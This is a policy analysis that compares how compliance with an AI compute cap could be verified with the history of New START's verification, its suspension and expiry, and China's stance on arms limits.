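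The records for a compute cap must therefore be continuous. Dean and Larsen's log shows when each job ran, so an auditor who knows how many chips exist can check that the hours add up. For 100,000 chips over 30 days, the research, customer service and idle time in the log should total 72 million chip-hours. If 3 million are missing, the auditor can't observe them afterward, so the rules must specify how to count them. Counting them as research would give the owner a reason to keep good logs.

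Violations of a compute cap are also harder to correct. A country with 20 warheads too many can take them off its missiles, and inspectors can confirm it. A developer that uses too many chip-hours can't return them, and it still has the model it trained. A regulator could subtract the excess from the next period's allowance, perhaps two hours for every hour over the cap. That would slow the developer's later work, but the developer would benefit from the extra work in the meantime.

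### A year's budget in one month

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 chips and may use 72 million chip-hours a year for research, about 8 percent of their total capacity. For eleven months it sells all its chip time to customers. At the start of the twelfth it moves every chip to research, and 30 days later it has used exactly its allowance.

The organisation has complied with the cap throughout. An auditor who visited in any of the first eleven months would have found no research. Yet if its chips each sustain 10^15 operations a second, the final month provides about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for one training run at more than twice California's threshold. If the organisation had spread its allowance evenly over the year, the same run would have taken all twelve months on about 8,300 chips.

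Waiting could also make each hour worth more. If the efficiency of training methods tripled every year, they would be about 2.7 times as efficient after eleven months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates a sixfold yearly gain, which would make training methods about five times as efficient over the same period, but that estimate is very uncertain. The organisation would benefit only if it could learn the new methods from others, since it had done no experiments of its own. Without those experiments, it might also waste part of the month on mistakes they would have caught.

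The year-end date creates another gap. The organisation could use this year's allowance in December and next year's in January, for a total of 144 million chip-hours in 60 days, without breaking the cap in either year.

The table divides the same allowance into shorter periods, treating a year as twelve 30-day months. At an even pace, the organisation would use 12 million chip-hours in any 60-day period.

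| Accounting period | Allowance (million chip-hours) | Time to use it with all chips | Most it could use in any 60 days (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 72 | 30 days | 144 |
| Quarter | 18 | 7.5 days | 36 |
| Month | 6 | 2.5 days | 18 |
| Two weeks | 2.8 | 28 hours | 16.8 |

Shortening the period the limit covers from a year to a month removes most of the problem, and shortening it further to two weeks adds little. Applying the limit to any twelve consecutive months would also close the gap at the end of the year. The organisation could still use its whole allowance in December, but it would then have to wait until the following December to do more research.

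Short periods have a drawback because research doesn't proceed evenly. The run described at the start, with 10,000 chips for 100 days, uses 24 million chip-hours, or 7.2 million a month. To stay within a monthly cap of 6 million, the organisation would have to stretch the run to 120 days and do no other research during that time. Backfire production was also uneven. The factory completed 16 aircraft in the year to July 1977 and 31 in the next, possibly because a shortage of parts had delayed some of them. The second year's production would have exceeded a yearly limit of 30, although the average over the two years was under 24.

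A regulator could make a short period easier for developers by letting them carry unused allowance forward. Treaty ceilings had no such provision. In September 2022 Russia was 160 deployed delivery vehicles below its limit, but this did not entitle it to exceed the limit later. If a compute cap allowed unlimited saving, an organisation that did no research for three years could use 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and efficiency gains would let it do more with those hours than it could have done when it saved them. With no saving allowed, developers would hurry to use what was left at the end of each period. A compromise would let them carry over perhaps a tenth of the allowance and reduce its value over time.

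The cap could also limit how many chips work on research at once. With a limit of 25,000, the organisation would need four months to use its yearly 72 million chip-hours. It could still run the 10,000-chip job at full speed. Because this limit applies to the number of chips in use at any moment, an auditor could check it on a surprise visit, if the auditor could tell which chips were doing research.

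All these calculations depend on the number of chips. With a million chips instead of 100,000, the organisation could use its yearly allowance in three days. New START addressed a similar problem by limiting launchers as well as warheads, and a compute cap could include a ceiling on chips. But New START allowed only 100 launchers and bombers beyond the 700 that could be deployed, a margin of 14 percent. If the slowed-down company were allowed the same margin over the 20,000 chips it uses for research, it would have 22,800 chips in total and would have to stop serving most of its customers.

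Counting the company's chips without capping them would burden it much less. The company would have to report new chips before switching them on, so the regulator would know how fast the company could use up its allowance. How much research the company could do before anyone noticed would depend on how often it reported. With 100,000 chips and a report every two weeks, it could use 33.6 million chip-hours between reports, nearly half of the yearly allowance in the example.

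## How New START's verification ended, 2020 to 2026

Russia stopped reporting its forces under New START in February 2023, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's ceilings, which remained in force for three more years. That period is the closest thing to a test of how long a declared total stays believable without regular reports.

### Inspections stopped first, then data

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. They kept exchanging data and notifications, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They swapped their figures on 1 March, a few days into the war (Bugos 2022, *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*). Kristensen called this "nothing short of amazing".

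In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia refused it. Moscow complained that closed airspace and visa difficulties kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, according to Wan's *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. In November Russia also indefinitely postponed a meeting of the commission where the two sides settled disputes about the treaty.

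On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, though not withdrawing from it. His Foreign Ministry promised to observe the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin would return only if Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into the talks. The Soviet negotiator Semenov had made a similar demand about allied submarines in 1972.

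Russia also accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack strategic sites that Russia had declared under the treaty. Ukraine had struck the air bases at Engels and Dyagilevo in December 2022. The bases' locations were well known, so the treaty data probably added little to the targeting. But a government has an obvious reason to stop reporting what is at its bomber bases when they are under attack.

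Russia stopped providing data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States held that Russia's suspension of the treaty had no legal force and responded with reversible countermeasures, listed in the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024). It began withholding its own data in March. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the clearance for their aircraft, and stopped sharing telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight. None of these countermeasures affected the treaty's ceilings.

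The State Department published the American totals for 1 March 2023: 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed delivery vehicles, and 800 launchers and bombers. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the department described the release as voluntary. The department's report to Congress in January 2024 gave the same 1,419 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. The next report, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), gave no American total. It listed only the missiles the United States eliminated in 2024, six Minuteman IIIs and the first stages of eight Trident IIs.

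### What Washington could still conclude

The Senate had made a yearly compliance report a condition of approving the treaty. After 2022, each report's assessment of Russian numbers was based on older information than the last. The findings below come from the State Department, Wan, Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Arms Control Association.

| Year covered | Finding on the limit of 1,550 warheads | Finding on larger violations |
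|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia was likely under it at the end of the year; any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant | No significant activity above the limits |
| 2023 | Russia likely did not exceed it | No significant activity above the limits as of 1 July |
| 2024 | No determination possible; Russia was probably close to it for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times | High confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limits |

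Washington's confidence that Russia was within the limit rose slightly in the second report, then fell in the third. In the first, the State Department had allowed that Russia might have exceeded the limit during 2022. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the department had "less confidence" in Russia's declarations but made no finding that Russia was over the limit. The second report was slightly firmer because it judged that Russia was "likely" within the limit for the whole year. Before the third report, the department had warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", as Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported.

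The department based the third finding on the missing data and inspections, and on how close Russia had been to the limit when it last reported.

| Date | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 1,389 | 1,458 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 1,474 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | Not reported |

The American warhead total rose by 126 in six months and fell by 95 in the next six, although the ceiling stayed the same and the number of launchers hardly changed. Totals move like this as submarines and missiles go in and out of service. Russia's total rose by 75 in the last six months it reported, to one warhead below the ceiling.

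If a total typically moves up or down by 75 warheads every six months, and each move is independent of the one before, the typical error in an old figure grows with the square root of its age. The error would be 150 warheads after two years. By February 2026, 41 months after Russia's last declaration, it would be nearly 200, or 13 percent of the 1,550 ceiling. If the errors follow a bell curve, a country that had declared 1,300 would have about a 95 percent chance of being under the ceiling after two years. For a country that had declared 1,549, the chance would drop to about even after the first unreported move. Checking a total close to its ceiling therefore requires more recent data than checking one well below it.

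That calculation leaves out Russia's promise and everything that American intelligence could see. The State Department wrote of an excess of "a small number", which suggests a much narrower range than 150, though the details are in a classified annex.

Satellites and other national technical means remained available, and two older agreements on announcing missile launches and large exercises remained in effect, though they don't cover warhead numbers. The State Department listed the information that was lost: the total, the figures for each base, the briefing and the count at inspections, and the notices that a missile had entered or left service. It added that the risk of being caught at an inspection had discouraged false declarations. It thought that even restoring all of this would not have removed every doubt about Russia's exact number of warheads in 2024.

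It also helped that most Russian missiles carried full loads, by Kristensen's estimate. Russia could therefore go far over the ceiling only by deploying more missiles, which satellites could see. Moscow couldn't judge the half-loaded American missiles that way, so its confidence in the American total probably fell faster than Washington's confidence in the Russian one.

Critics thought Washington was too relaxed. Schneider (2023), in *The Death of the New START Treaty*, called Washington's finding for 2022 "little more than wishful thinking". Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, objected to an under secretary of state's statement that there was no evidence of Russian noncompliance, arguing that such a claim misleads if the United States can't monitor compliance. This objection is right for an excess of 30 or 40 warheads, which nobody could have seen from outside, but much weaker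 for an excess of several hundred, because American intelligence would probably have noticed the extra missiles. By January 2025 the State Department was no longer claiming that Russia had complied with the warhead limit.

The State Department never found that Russia's conduct threatened American national security. A few dozen extra warheads make little difference to a country that already has about 1,500, so the ceiling could still be useful even if it held only approximately.

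### The offer and the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two sides would negotiate during that year. American experts disagreed about whether to accept, as did witnesses at a congressional hearing that December, according to the Congressional Research Service. Moscow has said that Washington never replied.

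New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Donald Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty "rather than extend" the old one. Six days later Russian officials said Russia would observe the main limits as long as the United States did. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records both statements.

Axios reported at the time that American and Russian envoys had made a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis says he thinks such a deal is worth little because it would keep the numbers but not the definitions or the checks, so each side could decide for itself what counted as deployed. He expected American submarines to go back to sea with more warheads, without the Russians knowing. The Antiwar.com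 article *State Department Official* reports that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's senior arms control official, later denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement".

DeCamp (2026) wrote in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that by late September 2026 there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers. That is fairly good evidence that neither side added launchers, which satellites can see, but poor evidence that neither added warheads. The American public has also lost an annual judgement on whether American satellites and sensors were good enough to monitor Russia. This judgement was part of the required reporting to the Senate, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes applied only while the treaty was in force.

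Ceilings without any checks are common in arms control. In Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a team sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their provisions for oversight. The agreements came from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University. The team used four levels:

- An independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
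- States report on themselves and nobody verifies it.
- States can raise concerns with one another, with no binding procedure.
- There is no oversight.

Nearly 40 percent of the agreements fell into the last group, the largest. A heading in the article applies the figure to "all regulated weapons", but the team counted agreements and gave a minor local pact the same weight as START I. It sorted them quickly, at a two-day research event in April 2026. The levels describe what governments agreed to on paper, so Wan and colleagues class New START as verified, although it had no independent body and, for its last six years, no inspections. If anything, then, the 40 percent understates how often limits go unchecked. The team found 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

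### Shenzhen and China's refusal

No talks on a successor treaty followed the expiry. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to discuss Russia's offer, and in September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday".

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. The White House said they had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and would hold dialogues on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis. The leaders announced no concrete agreement on arms control, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

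Chinese state media and the Kremlin issued their own account, which called the outcome a "peace declaration". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), the declaration committed the leaders to "upholding strategic stability and international security" and also covered reform of the United Nations, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court. The pledge on strategic stability included nothing that inspectors could count.

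China objects to limits because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and it wants them to make large cuts first. When New START expired, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China's nuclear forces were "not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia" and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Outlook India (2026) gives SIPRI's estimates of 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

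An equal ceiling at New START's level would hardly have constrained China. SIPRI estimates that China's stockpile has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. At that rate China would need nine years to reach 1,550, even if it deployed every warhead, so the number can't explain Beijing's reluctance. One likely reason is that inspections and base-by-base data would endanger a small force more than a large one, because an enemy could hope to destroy most of it. Another is that each year without an agreement narrows the gap with the United States, so China can expect better terms later. A ceiling in proportion to present stockpiles would be worse for China, since it would fix the American arsenal at eight times the size of its own.

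Washington has the opposite worry. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said that real arms control is impossible without China. A congressional commission warned in 2023 of a "two-nuclear-peer" threat, meaning that the United States might have to deter Russia and China at once. If all three countries had equal ceilings of 1,550 warheads, the United States would face a combined 3,100. No set of totals can let each country match the other two combined. If the United States had as many warheads as Russia and China together, Russia could match the United States and China together only if China had none. This problem did not arise in the arms treaties because they had two parties.

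Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at nine to one, which is about the same as the ratio in warheads. China might well respond to a compute ceiling in the same way, by asking the leader to cut first. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggests that nuclear arms control start with smaller steps, such as pausing tests, sharing some information and giving notice of large exercises.

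### Why figures on compute would age faster

Warhead totals change slowly because crews have to move heavy objects. Compute grows much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is roughly 5 percent every two weeks. Russia's declared warheads took six months to rise by 5 percent, a large change for Russia.

| Age of the last report | Growth in computing capacity since then |
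|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5% |
| Three months | 35% |
| Six months | 82% |
| Three years, as long as Russia withheld its data | 36-fold |

An outsider could project steady growth forward but would miss the jump in a developer's capacity when a new data centre opens. New START's six-monthly data exchange would therefore be far too slow for compute, and even Dean and Larsen's fortnightly report would be about as stale by its due date as a warhead declaration.

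A company can change how it uses its chips faster still. If the reports stopped, satellites and sales records might still give a rough count of the chips. But the slowed-down company with 100,000 chips, 20,000 of them on capabilities work, could then be using anywhere from none to all of them for that work. Washington learned much more from a count of Russian missiles, because those missiles had little room for extra warheads.

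The older methods of checking would also miss large violations of a cap on AI compute. In 2024 the State Department could rule out large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's ceiling because a large build-up would have been visible. But an AI developer could move tens of thousands of chips from serving customers to research in a day, and the building would look the same from above. Outsiders would have to rely on customers or staff who were willing to talk.

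Restoring the checks would also repair less under a compute cap than under a warhead cap, because inspectors can recount warheads after a gap in reporting but not the research hours a developer used during it.
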